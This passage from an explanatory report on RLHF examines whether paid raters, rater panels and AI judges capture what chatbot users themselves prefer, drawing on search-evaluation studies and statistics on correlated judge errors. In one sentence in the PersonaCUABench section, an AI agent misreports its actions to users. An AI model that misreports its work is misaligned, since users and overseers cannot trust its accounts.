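Companies now mix these sources. In 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. It didn't disclose how much weight each signal gets or who supplies the "primary reward signal" it mentions. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply them.

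Anthropic's Transparency Hub states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, may include users' feedback and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation and AI-generated data among the company's other sources. *Anthropic*, a page from an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "preference selection" among crowdworkers' tasks. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a current chatbot has learned only from contractors or mainly from its users.

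### A worked example

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of judges choose A, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

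Suppose many users send a chatbot the same prompt, and it can give a long or a short answer. Sixty percent of the users want the long one, but 90% of the paid raters who judge the answers pick it, perhaps because it looks more thorough and they don't have to use it. The reward gap in favour of the long answer is ln 1.5 (0.41) if users supply the labels and ln 9 (2.20) if raters do.

The language model then trains against these rewards. Let g be the reward gap, q the share of long answers, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model starts out giving each answer half the time, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

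g·q − β·[q ln(q / 0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.5)]

The first term rewards long answers, and the second is the penalty. The maximum is where ln(q / (1 − q)) = g / β, so the odds of a long answer are e^(g/β). When β is 0.5, these odds are the square of the odds among the judges, so 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1, and 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1.

| Who supplied the labels | Judges choosing the long answer | Reward gap | Long answers after training |
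|---|---|---|---|
| Askers | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| Raters | 90% | 2.20 | 99% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model would match the judges' shares exactly. Any smaller weight exaggerates the majority's preference, whoever the judges are.

The 40% of askers who want a short answer usually don't get one from either model. The model that learned from askers gives them one 31% of the time, and the model that learned from raters does so 1% of the time. Learning from askers doesn't solve this problem, because the model still can't distinguish the askers who want a short answer from those who don't.

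The model that learned from raters satisfies more askers overall, 60% compared with 54%. A model that can't tell askers apart satisfies the most people by always giving the more popular answer, and the raters' labels push it closer to doing so. The raters do more damage if they favour the less popular answer. If 60% of askers wanted the short answer and raters still picked the long one 90% of the time, the model that learned from raters would satisfy only 40% of askers, while the one that learned from askers would still satisfy 54%.

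To do better than 60%, the model needs some information about the individual, such as a request for short answers or a record of what that person preferred before. Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a profile of the participant, so researchers can study this. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised fine-tuning, uses PRISM because few other datasets have the necessary features.

Real reward models can discount minority preferences more than the formula suggests. When Zhang and colleagues tested standard reward models on pairs of replies that had divided annotators, the models favoured one reply about as strongly as when annotators agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's choice instead of the majority vote.

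Bai and colleagues found that scores from reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted very accurately how often crowdworkers would choose one reply over another. But a model can be accurate on average without detecting which pairs of replies people disagree about. If judges pick the favoured reply 75% of the time on average, a model that predicts 75% for every pair is accurate overall, even though it treats divisive pairs the same as all the others.

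The example assumes that people have stable preferences, which they don't always, and its 90% figure is invented. Researchers would have to measure how often real raters and askers choose differently.

### When an observer's judgment is the right one

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in RLHF. Each implies a different standard for a good label, so not every preference label is meant to record what the asker wants.

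In the "extension" role, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers don't have time to judge. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, mainly because its researchers described the model as aligned to their own preferences and favoured contractors who agreed with them.

Annotators can instead provide evidence, giving the designers a reason to believe, for example, that a medical dosage is correct or that a community would find a word offensive. Annotators need relevant knowledge to judge the dosage, while a representative group is usually the best guide to what a community finds offensive. Coyne interprets Anthropic's 2022 work this way because Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

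The third role is authority, in which a representative group of annotators could have some right to decide how a chatbot behaves, much like a small legislature. Its decisions would count because of whom the group represents, even if there were no correct answer. Coyne recommends this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. A lone crowdworker doesn't have this authority. The designers would also have to agree to be bound by the group's decisions.

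An observer's judgment replaces the asker's only when developers use it as evidence of what the asker wants. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help plan a bank robbery and a rater prefers the reply that refuses. The rater may know that the asker wanted a plan, but the label can still be correct as an application of company policy, as evidence that the plan would be harmful, or as a decision on the public's behalf. A label that applies a harm policy doesn't need to record what the asker wants, and letting the asker choose it would make it worse.

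Helpfulness in InstructGPT is a harder case because the researchers' standard, which the contractors were extending, was the user's intention. Coyne allows for such cases, and argues that designers who want to track something outside themselves should choose annotators for their ability to track it. By that reasoning, the customers were the natural judges of helpfulness, and the contractors were a substitute for them.

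The roles also call for different quality checks. Agreement among annotators is a reasonable check when they apply a company's policy or judge a fact, but a poor one when they represent people who want different things. Bai and colleagues encountered a related problem when they had crowdworkers review each other's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting workers by agreement could have removed some of the people asking the most demanding questions.

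Instructions seldom make the annotators' role clear. If annotators are told only to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, one may apply what they take to be company policy, another their own views, and a third what most people would think. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

The roles can be hard to separate, as with the length of an answer. Coyne treats style as largely the designers' decision, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. A company can choose to make its chatbot brief and hire contractors to apply that choice when they label answers. If it then announces that users prefer brief answers because the contractors did, it is using the same labels as evidence about users, who may have wanted longer ones.

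## Do outside raters choose the answer the asker would have chosen?

No one seems to have published how often outside raters choose the answer the asker would have chosen in the comparisons used to train chatbots. Researchers first tested the question in web search, where people were slightly better than strangers at judging results for their own queries. Newer studies of chatbots mostly compare AI judges with users, or ask human raters about made-up users.

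### Searchers judge their own queries

Search companies pay assessors to judge results for queries sampled from their logs. An assessor who sees the query "Tyler Perry" has to guess whether the person who typed it wanted the American film-maker's films, his life story or the latest news about him. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured how this guessing affects ratings by comparing them with ratings from the people who made the queries.

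The researchers couldn't identify the people behind logged queries, so they invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their own Google histories and submit searches they had made for personal reasons. Over 19 weeks, this produced 23,530 queries, each from a known assessor.

During the next seven weeks, assessors compared pairs of result lists, each with ten results. The instructions asked which list they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query", and they could also say they had no preference. Each assessor was given any of their own queries that were in the test, plus five of other people's. The screen didn't show whose query it was, so assessors could recognise their own only from memory.

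For five of the tests, Chouldechova and Mease built the lists so that one was better on average, assuming that Google's own ordering usually beats a reshuffled version. Choosing the better list scored +1, no preference 0, and choosing the worse list −1. Owners had the higher average in all five tests, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The table shows how many assessments each group needed to establish which list was better.

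| Better list | Worse list | Strangers needed | Owners needed | Saving | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's top result, then its 12th to 20th | The same top result, then the 42nd to 50th | 24 | 19 | 21% | Yes |
| Google's top ten | The same ten with two higher results and two lower ones swapped | 322 | 191 | 41% | Yes |
| Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% | No |
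| Google's top result, then its 12th to 20th | The same list with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,545 | 1,381 | 11% | No |
| Google's top ten for a long query | The top ten for that query without its third word | 43 | 24 | 44% | Yes |

The differences behind these savings were small, even where the savings look large. Owners' average scores were 0.003 to 0.049 higher than strangers'. The average would rise by 0.05, about as much as the largest difference, if five more people in every 100 chose the better list instead of having no preference.

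Small differences in average score matter because the number of assessments needed is inversely proportional to the square of that average. If strangers average 0.10 and owners 0.12, with the same spread, owners need (0.10 / 0.12)², or 69%, as many assessments as strangers. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.32, owners need 88% as many. Owners are therefore most useful when the lists are hard to tell apart.

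How owners did better than strangers depended on the lists being compared. When the choice was between results from far down Google's ranking, owners were less likely than strangers to have no preference, but they chose the worse list about as often. When the worse list came from a query with a missing word, such as "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" without "Mastercard", owners chose it less often than strangers did. Someone who wanted to know about that card's warranty would probably notice that the results were less relevant.

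Memory may have helped owners in another way. The two largest savings come from tests in which the better list was Google's ordinary top ten, which owners may have seen when they first searched. Comparing the 12th to 20th results with the 42nd to 50th avoids this problem, because both lists differed from the original page below the top result. Owners still saved 21% in that test, which is the cleanest evidence in the study. Memory can't have been a large advantage in every test, because owners could also choose a familiar list when the 11th and 12th results were moved up, and they saved nothing.

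However, some of the queries were months old when their owners judged the results. A person who has already gotten the credit card may not remember exactly what they wanted to know. Owners might have done better judging the results on the day they searched.

The study also doesn't show how often a stranger chose the same list as the owner. Chouldechova and Mease scored both groups against Google's ranking, and two groups can have similar average scores while disagreeing about many queries. An owner who preferred the other list may have been right about their own search, since Google's ranking was better only on average.

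### The test that matched live traffic

For a sixth test, Chouldechova and Mease used a real change that Google was considering for its search algorithm. Assessors had judged the change fairly negatively, but measurements of live traffic had been much closer to neutral. This was unusual because Google's evaluation methods had mostly agreed in the past.

The new test used 4,420 of the collected queries. Strangers again disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, matching the result from live traffic. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

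This is the most relevant result for chatbots, because strangers' ratings would have led the company towards a different decision. But it is one case, and outsiders can't check it because Chouldechova and Mease revealed neither the change nor the traffic data. They admit that this keeps the argument from convincing readers.

Chouldechova and Mease also explain why companies rarely ask query owners to rate results. Assessors drop out of long studies, leaving their queries without an owner. People also choose which queries to share, and the submitted queries had about half as many spelling errors as a random sample from Google's US logs. Even so, the researchers expected the method to spread as search engines personalised their results, because strangers' judgments of personalised results might become "completely useless" for many experiments. Microsoft's Bing later used searchers' own feedback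 to choose which AI models should label its results, as a later section describes.

### Why strangers can still rank search engines

Older research seems to point the other way. The US standards agency NIST runs TREC, a series of workshops that give search researchers shared test collections of documents, search topics and judgments of which documents are relevant to which topics. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether it matters who makes these judgments. Assessors differed substantially about which documents were relevant, but the ranking of search systems hardly changed. According to Chouldechova and Mease's summary of the work, it made little difference to the ranking whether the judge had written the topic.

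*Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) compared relevance judgments from experts who had written the search topics, experts who hadn't, and people who were neither experts nor topic authors. Agreement between the groups was low. Changing the judges caused small but consistent shifts in the search systems' scores and rankings. The researchers concluded that non-experts may be able to replace the other judges if users of the data are cautious about comparing systems, but that topic authors are preferable.

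These findings are compatible with Chouldechova and Mease's, because Voorhees studied whether the order of systems survives a change of judge, while Chouldechova and Mease measured how much work it takes to establish the order. Suppose search engine A returns a useful page for 60% of queries and engine B for 50%, and strangers judge each page correctly 80% of the time, whichever engine it came from. They will call A's page useful 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and B's 50% of the time. A still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six, and strangers need nearly three times as many judgments to detect it as askers would.

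Strangers rank the two engines correctly in this example because their mistakes affect both equally. If they wrongly approved 40% of B's useless pages instead of 20%, perhaps because those pages looked more thorough, B's score would rise to 60% and it would overtake A. Something similar may have happened in Google's sixth test, with strangers misjudging the very thing that the change affected.

Relying on outside raters is riskier when training a chatbot than when ranking search engines. A researcher who ranks a few finished systems only needs their average scores to be in the right order. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it can pick up any preference that raters share but askers don't.

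Who counted as the "owner" also differed. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* that the people who write TREC topics don't necessarily need the information. They are more like crowdworkers inventing a prompt than people with their own question. An outside rater has less to misjudge when the topic's writer had no real need.

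Wakeling and colleagues asked 20 people at the University of Sheffield to each describe two searches they had recently done or were about to do. The participants then judged whether web pages were relevant to their own searches and to other people's. They knew less about other people's topics, found them less interesting and took longer over them, but their judgments still agreed closely with those of the original searchers.

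One likely reason is that the outsiders knew much more than Google's assessors, who saw only the query. The outsiders could read what each searcher had written about what they were looking for, why they wanted it, and what would count as a relevant page. One searcher, for example, wanted to understand which features of modern economics had allowed the 2008 recession to happen, and said that pages covering only the period itself were not relevant. The outsiders' task was also easier, since deciding whether a page is relevant takes less insight than choosing between two similar lists.

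If missing information is the main problem, companies could improve outside raters' labels by asking some users to explain what they need. That wouldn't help with preferences that people find hard to put into words, such as how much detail they like. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same raters the same real searches with and without the user's explanation.

### AI judges and users' own scores

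Some recent chatbot studies do include ratings from the people who had the conversations. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersTurnBench, which uses conversations in which Chinese speakers planned recipes, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill with an AI assistant. Each participant then rated every reply they had received from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). The researchers tested how well automated judges could predict 6,474 of these ratings, given by 90 users.

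Five of the judges were language models that saw the conversation but not the user's history. Another judge first summarised how the user had rated replies in other kinds of task, such as gift planning when the test was about travel. Its scores were also adjusted to match the spread of that user's past ratings. A much simpler method copied the rating the user had given the most similar earlier reply. The F1 scores in the table measure how well each method found the replies that users had rated 3 or lower.

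| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for replies rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI judges without the user's history | 0.13–0.21 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| AI judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The judges without any history did very poorly, and most did no better than a program that flagged every reply as unsatisfactory. Users rated about 16% of replies in the full collection of conversations 3 or lower, so such a program would have an F1 of about 0.27.

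Copying an old rating works well, which suggests that much of the improvement in correlation comes from knowing how generous a person is. Some people give mostly fives and others give mostly threes. Because the correlation is computed across all users, a judge can raise it just by learning who gives high scores.

Knowing how generous a rater is doesn't help predict which of two replies that person would prefer, because a generous rater is generous to both. So the increase from about 0.2 to 0.36 probably overstates how much the history would help with the comparisons used in RLHF. But the judge with the full history was clearly better than copying at finding unsatisfactory replies, which suggests that it had also learned something about what each user wanted.

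All the judges in the main comparison ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-5.4-mini on a subset of 20 users, the correlation for the judge given a history rose from 0.34 to 0.42. They didn't report GPT-5.4-mini's correlation without the history, and a stronger judge might depend on the history less. The participants' needs were only partly their own, because the researchers supplied the background for each task and asked participants to follow their real preferences within it.

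In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a user's interests from papers the user chooses and writes reports to suit those interests. It did well in automated tests with simulated users. The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each as they used it for their own questions.

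The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. Their complaints about the rest included nine common problems that the automated tests had missed. For instance, some reports were too vague, and some suggestions would have narrowed the question too much.

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four AI judges could predict the complaints. They gave the judges the information the user had seen, a definition of the problem, and six examples. For every output a user had disliked, the test included two the same user had liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that.

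The test included only about 280 unsatisfactory outputs, spread over many kinds of problem, so it could have missed a modest ability to predict complaints. Balepur and colleagues also accept that a different prompt, or a judge trained on more feedback, might do better. Still, a company relying on these judges would have had little warning of what its users disliked.

Both studies compared users with AI judges, so they don't show how paid human raters would have done. Studies with real users are uncommon in this field. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 language processing conference and found that only two had run studies with real end users.

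### People guessing what someone else would like

Human raters often disagree when they guess what would satisfy another person. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), raters read pairs of conversations in which an AI assistant helped a user book a hotel or restaurant. They chose the assistant they thought the user would find more satisfying, or answered "About the same". Two raters judged each of the 175 pairs.

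The two raters gave the same answer for 47.4% of pairs. Their kappa was 0.19, which implies that they would have agreed on about 35% of pairs by chance. When the researchers left out pairs that either rater had called a tie, agreement rose to 65.1%, compared with about 50% for coin tosses.

Two raters who agree this rarely can't both reliably choose the answer the user wanted. If one matched the user on 90% of the pairs, the other could do so on at most 57.4%, because the raters agree whenever both match the user.

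However, language models played the users, each with an assigned personality trait such as openness or disagreeableness, so there was no real user's answer to match. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the result "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction". They also report that human raters agreed with two AI judges more often (59.0%) than with each other, and take this as support for the AI judges. This agreement suggests that the AI judges are reasonable stand-ins for human observers, but it can't show that either group was right without a real user's answer.

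In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted facts about 47 users from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and paired those facts with questions from a different dataset. Three outside raters, rather than the users themselves, then judged whether an answer tailored to the facts was better than a generic one. The users hadn't asked the questions, so the study had no askers whose choices could be compared with the raters'.

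The raters agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. They judged 54.6% of the tailored answers no better than the generic ones, while AI judges gave the tailored answers higher scores. Some AI judges favoured answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, in phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to the human raters.

In an earlier step, five AI models and three people decided which facts about a user should affect an answer. Each person selected about 20% of the facts, and the models selected 40–60%. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people, and 0.30 between a model and a person. The users might have agreed with either group. Zhang, Liu and August treated the human majority as the standard for this step, though they say that the person receiving a personalised answer should ideally judge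 it.

### When the person with the need disagrees with everyone watching

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared outside judges with the users who needed help, but those users were played by another language model. They gave 44 simulated users the instructions for 74 online tasks, such as making an offer to a freelancer. Each user asked an AI agent for help in its own words, without passing on the original instructions. Afterwards, the user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5.

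A separate copy of the model that played the users acted as an outside judge. Two human annotators also rated 990 of the results, using the conversation and the user's profile but not the hidden instructions. The annotators agreed more with the outside judge (weighted kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44).

A developer who used the human annotators to choose between these two sources of ratings would pick the outside judge. But the simulated user's ratings better distinguished successful tasks from failed ones. For tasks that involved finding information, the simulated user's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the success score, compared with 0.33 for the judge's. For tasks that involved taking an action, the simulated user rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 62% of the time, and the judge did so 56% of the time, counting ties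 as half.

The simulated user had an advantage because it worked from the same instructions that determined success. The outside judge also saw those instructions, but its job was to score the agent against what the user had said and who the user was. The result is best read as showing that people who see a conversation from outside can agree with one another and still miss part of what the user wanted, but it doesn't show how large this effect is for real people. Li, Cao and colleagues warn that simulated ratings can't replace real users' feedback.

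The simulated users also made serious mistakes. In 56% of cases where an action had failed, they believed it was done. The figure was 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. Some of these "failures" were tasks where the user had asked the agent to stop and show a draft first, so the user had good reason to be content. In others, the agent had misreported what it did, which can mislead even a user who knows what they wanted if they can't check whether the report is true.

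### The comparison missing from RLHF research

None of these studies gives the same pairs of chatbot replies to real askers and to paid raters who follow a company's labelling instructions. The closest comparison in the work on training data is probably Anthropic's check in which crowdworkers reviewed each other's conversations, but the workers had made up many of their requests.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for studying people as they use language models. It covers five tasks, including crossword puzzles, question answering and summarising text, and records the whole exchange between the person and the model. A researcher could adapt this kind of setup by showing users two replies at some point in the exchange, recording their choice, and later giving the saved exchange to outside raters.

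In a study comparing raters with askers, the askers would need to bring questions they wanted answered and choose a reply before seeing anyone else's opinion. Some of them should choose again later, because raters can't be expected to match askers' choices more often than askers match their own earlier ones. About 1,000 independent comparisons would be enough to estimate the overall rate of agreement to within three percentage points. Finding out whether raters do worse on particular subjects or for particular groups of people would take more comparisons.

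The rate of agreement isn't enough to show how much harm the raters' labels do. Suppose askers choose between a long and a short reply 100 times and prefer the long one 60 times, and raters agree with them 80 times. Raters also choose the long reply 60 times if the 20 disagreements are evenly split, but 80 times if they chose the long reply in all 20. Under the formula in the previous section, with a penalty weight of 0.5 and a model that can't tell the 100 choices apart, the chatbot would give long replies 69% of the time with the first set of labels and 94% with the second.

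## Can more raters, closer raters or AI raters recover the person's own answer?

More raters, closer raters and AI raters can recover the person's own answer only in part. Adding raters cancels out their individual mistakes, but not a mistake they all make. That shared mistake may be somewhat smaller among raters who resemble the person. Asking people or AI models to predict the person's answer has helped little in the studies that tested it. Without any of the person's own answers, a developer can't tell how large the shared mistake is.

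### Why averaging stops helping

Suppose raters score how angry people are on a numerical scale. Each score is then a sum of three parts:

rating = T + C + E

T is the person's true anger, C is an error that every rater makes about that person, and E is an error that only one rater makes. If a man squints into the sun, C is the extra anger that every rater sees in his face. E might come from one rater's lapse of attention.

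Suppose, using invented numbers, that T has a variance of 1, C a variance of 0.36 and E a variance of 0.64. Assume that all three are independent and that the errors average zero. Averaging n raters reduces the variance of the individual errors to 0.64/n, but it doesn't reduce C, which is the same in every rating. The mean squared error of the average is therefore 0.36 + 0.64/n.

| Raters | Mean squared error | Correlation with a second panel of the same size | Correlation with the truth |
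|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The third column is the reliability of the average, 1.36 / (1.36 + 0.64/n), and the last is its correlation with the truth, 1 / √(1.36 + 0.64/n). Hiring five raters instead of one halves the error, which is often worth the money, but hiring another 95 removes only a quarter of the remaining error. Reliability is the only one of these measures that a developer can calculate from ratings alone, and it approaches 1 as raters are added, while the correlation with the truth levels off near 0.86.

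You can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the raters' agreement comes from shared error. Two raters' scores have a covariance of 1.36, which is the variance of the truth (T) plus the variance of the shared error (C). If T had a variance of 1.36 and there were no shared error, a large panel would correlate almost perfectly with the truth. If T had a variance of 0.36 and C a variance of 1, the covariance would be the same, but even an unlimited panel would correlate with the truth at only 0.51.

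If we also had the people's own scores, we could isolate the variance of T. It equals the covariance between a rater's score and the person's own, as long as any errors in the person's score are unrelated to T and to the raters' errors.

In real data, the errors that raters share don't always average to zero. The WRIME readers, for example, consistently underrated anger. A constant bias adds its square to the mean squared error, however many raters there are.

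### How many independent judges is an AI panel worth?

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of raters. If all raters have equally large errors and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, n raters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example above ρ is 0.36, so 100 raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. Adding more raters cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.8.

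*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

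The panel's majority vote was right for 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right for 71.8%. In a simulation where the models' errors were independent, the panel reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The errors of better models aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of chatbot replies with reference answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an error correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs, and provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

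A panel with more independent judges can still be less accurate. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right for 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. The formula for the effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap and doesn't account for how often they occur.

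Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the AI panel. But this estimate also uses the majority of 100 people as the standard, so if nearly everyone misread an item in the same way, the misreading would count as the correct answer. When raters label other people's feelings, a developer needs to find these shared misreadings.

Asking one model the same question several times is even less useful, because it repeats that model's own error as well as the shared error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average score of nine human raters at only 0.275 for LLaMA and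 0.340 for Qwen.

LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate. Its scores were 27.7 points from the human average, compared with 18.6 for Qwen, and both models were too generous. The models agreed with each other (0.53) more than either agreed with the human raters. The answers were written by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. Larger judges would probably match people better. The human raters were observers too, so the study shows that a consistent judge can disagree with other observers. It included no askers, so neither the models' scores nor the human raters' could be compared with an asker's own.

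### Can statistics find the truth behind the votes?

A majority vote counts careless and careful raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to weight raters by their estimated error rates. Their examples were patient records, and the method was meant to work even when the patient's "true" response was unavailable. Researchers still use it to combine crowdworkers' labels.

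The method treats the correct label for each case as a hidden class. It gives each rater a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, that shows how often the rater gives each answer when the hidden class is, say, "angry" or "not angry". The calculation goes as follows:

1. Give every case a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and estimate each rater's error rates from them.
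3. Recalculate the probability of each class for every case, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For example, suppose half of all clips show angry people. Rater A is right 90% of the time, whether or not the person is angry, B 80% and C 60%. A says the person in one clip is angry, and B and C disagree. A's answer multiplies the odds of anger by 0.9/0.1, or 9. B's divides them by 4 and C's by 1.5. The final odds are 1.5 to 1, a 60% probability of anger, so A outvotes the other two.

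This works well when a few careless raters are mixed in with good ones. However, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that it assumes raters' answers are independent once the true class is fixed, so knowing that one rater got a clip wrong must not make it more likely that another did.

The scowl example from the first section shows what happens when this fails. Suppose that in 10,000 clips, 9,500 people look angry and 3,000 are angry, including none who don't look it. Three raters label each clip by how the person looks, and each mislabels a random 5% of clips. Their answers are independent given how the person looks, but not given how the person feels, because the raters nearly always make the same mistake about the 6,500 people who look angry but aren't.

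With enough clips, the hidden class the method estimates will therefore be "looks angry", because that class fits its assumption. The method will estimate that each rater is 95% accurate, but measured against what the people felt, each rater is correct on 36.5% of clips. The developer couldn't see this discrepancy in the output, and might even be reassured by the good fit.

*DAiSEE* (2016) used the method to produce what it calls ground truth for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration in 9,068 video snippets. If the annotators shared a mistaken idea of what boredom looks like, the labels contain the same mistake.

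Kohli also tried the method on the nine AI judges. It was right for 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly worse than the plain majority vote. On a different reasoning task, it was slightly better than the majority vote, at 89.5% to 88.7%. Across four datasets, no method that gave stable results closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved, even when it could use correct answers to set the weights.

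Medical statisticians know this problem because they often have to estimate the accuracy of several tests for a disease when no test is perfect. Two blood tests that measure the same substance can both be wrong about the same patient. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, ignoring this can bias estimates of how accurate the tests are and how common the disease is. Models can allow for tests that fail together, but the analyst needs to know which ones do, ideally from how the tests work. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers can't always tell whether tests depend on each other in this way. Researchers are still looking for better models, for instance in a July 2026 simulation study by Okkaoglu, Welton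 and colleagues, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

When only some raters share an error, the others can help correct it. Hossain and colleagues looked at 319 pairs of replies on which the majority of their ten smaller judges was wrong. Removing one cluster of judges with similar errors made the majority correct on 104 of those pairs. But the researchers needed reference answers to identify that cluster.

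A developer therefore needs information from outside the panel to tell a shared perception from the truth. That could be some of the subjects' own answers, whose use is covered in a later section, or evidence whose errors have different causes from the raters' errors. A doctor may be able to order a different kind of test, but someone labelling faces has fewer options because every additional rater looks at the same face.

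### Raters who resemble the subject

Choosing raters with a background similar to the person's can reduce the error that raters share. Some of that error comes from unfamiliarity, as when outsiders mistake a group's slang for an insult or miss an understatement that members would recognise. The rest comes from information missing from the post or recording, which a rater of the same age, gender and race has no more access to than anyone else.

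In the equation above, suppose 0.10 of the shared error variance of 0.36 comes from unfamiliarity and 0.26 from missing information. Using raters from the subject's own group would remove the 0.10. Seven of these raters would have a mean squared error of 0.35, which is lower than any number of outsiders could achieve, but adding more of them could never bring it below 0.26.

In the study of 729 social media posts, matching raters to authors helped only a little. Matching on three broad traits is crude, and a close friend would presumably do better than a stranger of the same age. Members of a group can also make the same mistakes about each other, especially about someone who isn't typical of the group.

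### Raters asked to predict someone else's reaction

Another approach is to ask raters how a comment would strike somebody else, instead of only asking how it strikes them. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, using 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news videos. They aimed to have about 20 people rate each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it.

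The researchers compared each group's majority answers. The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how closely two possible substitutes, the judges' own reactions and their predictions for a group, agree with what that group found offensive. It covers 1,110 comments on politics in general and 600 on abortion.

| Group whose offence is the target | Judges | General: judges' own reactions | General: judges' predictions | Abortion: judges' own reactions | Abortion: judges' predictions |
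|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

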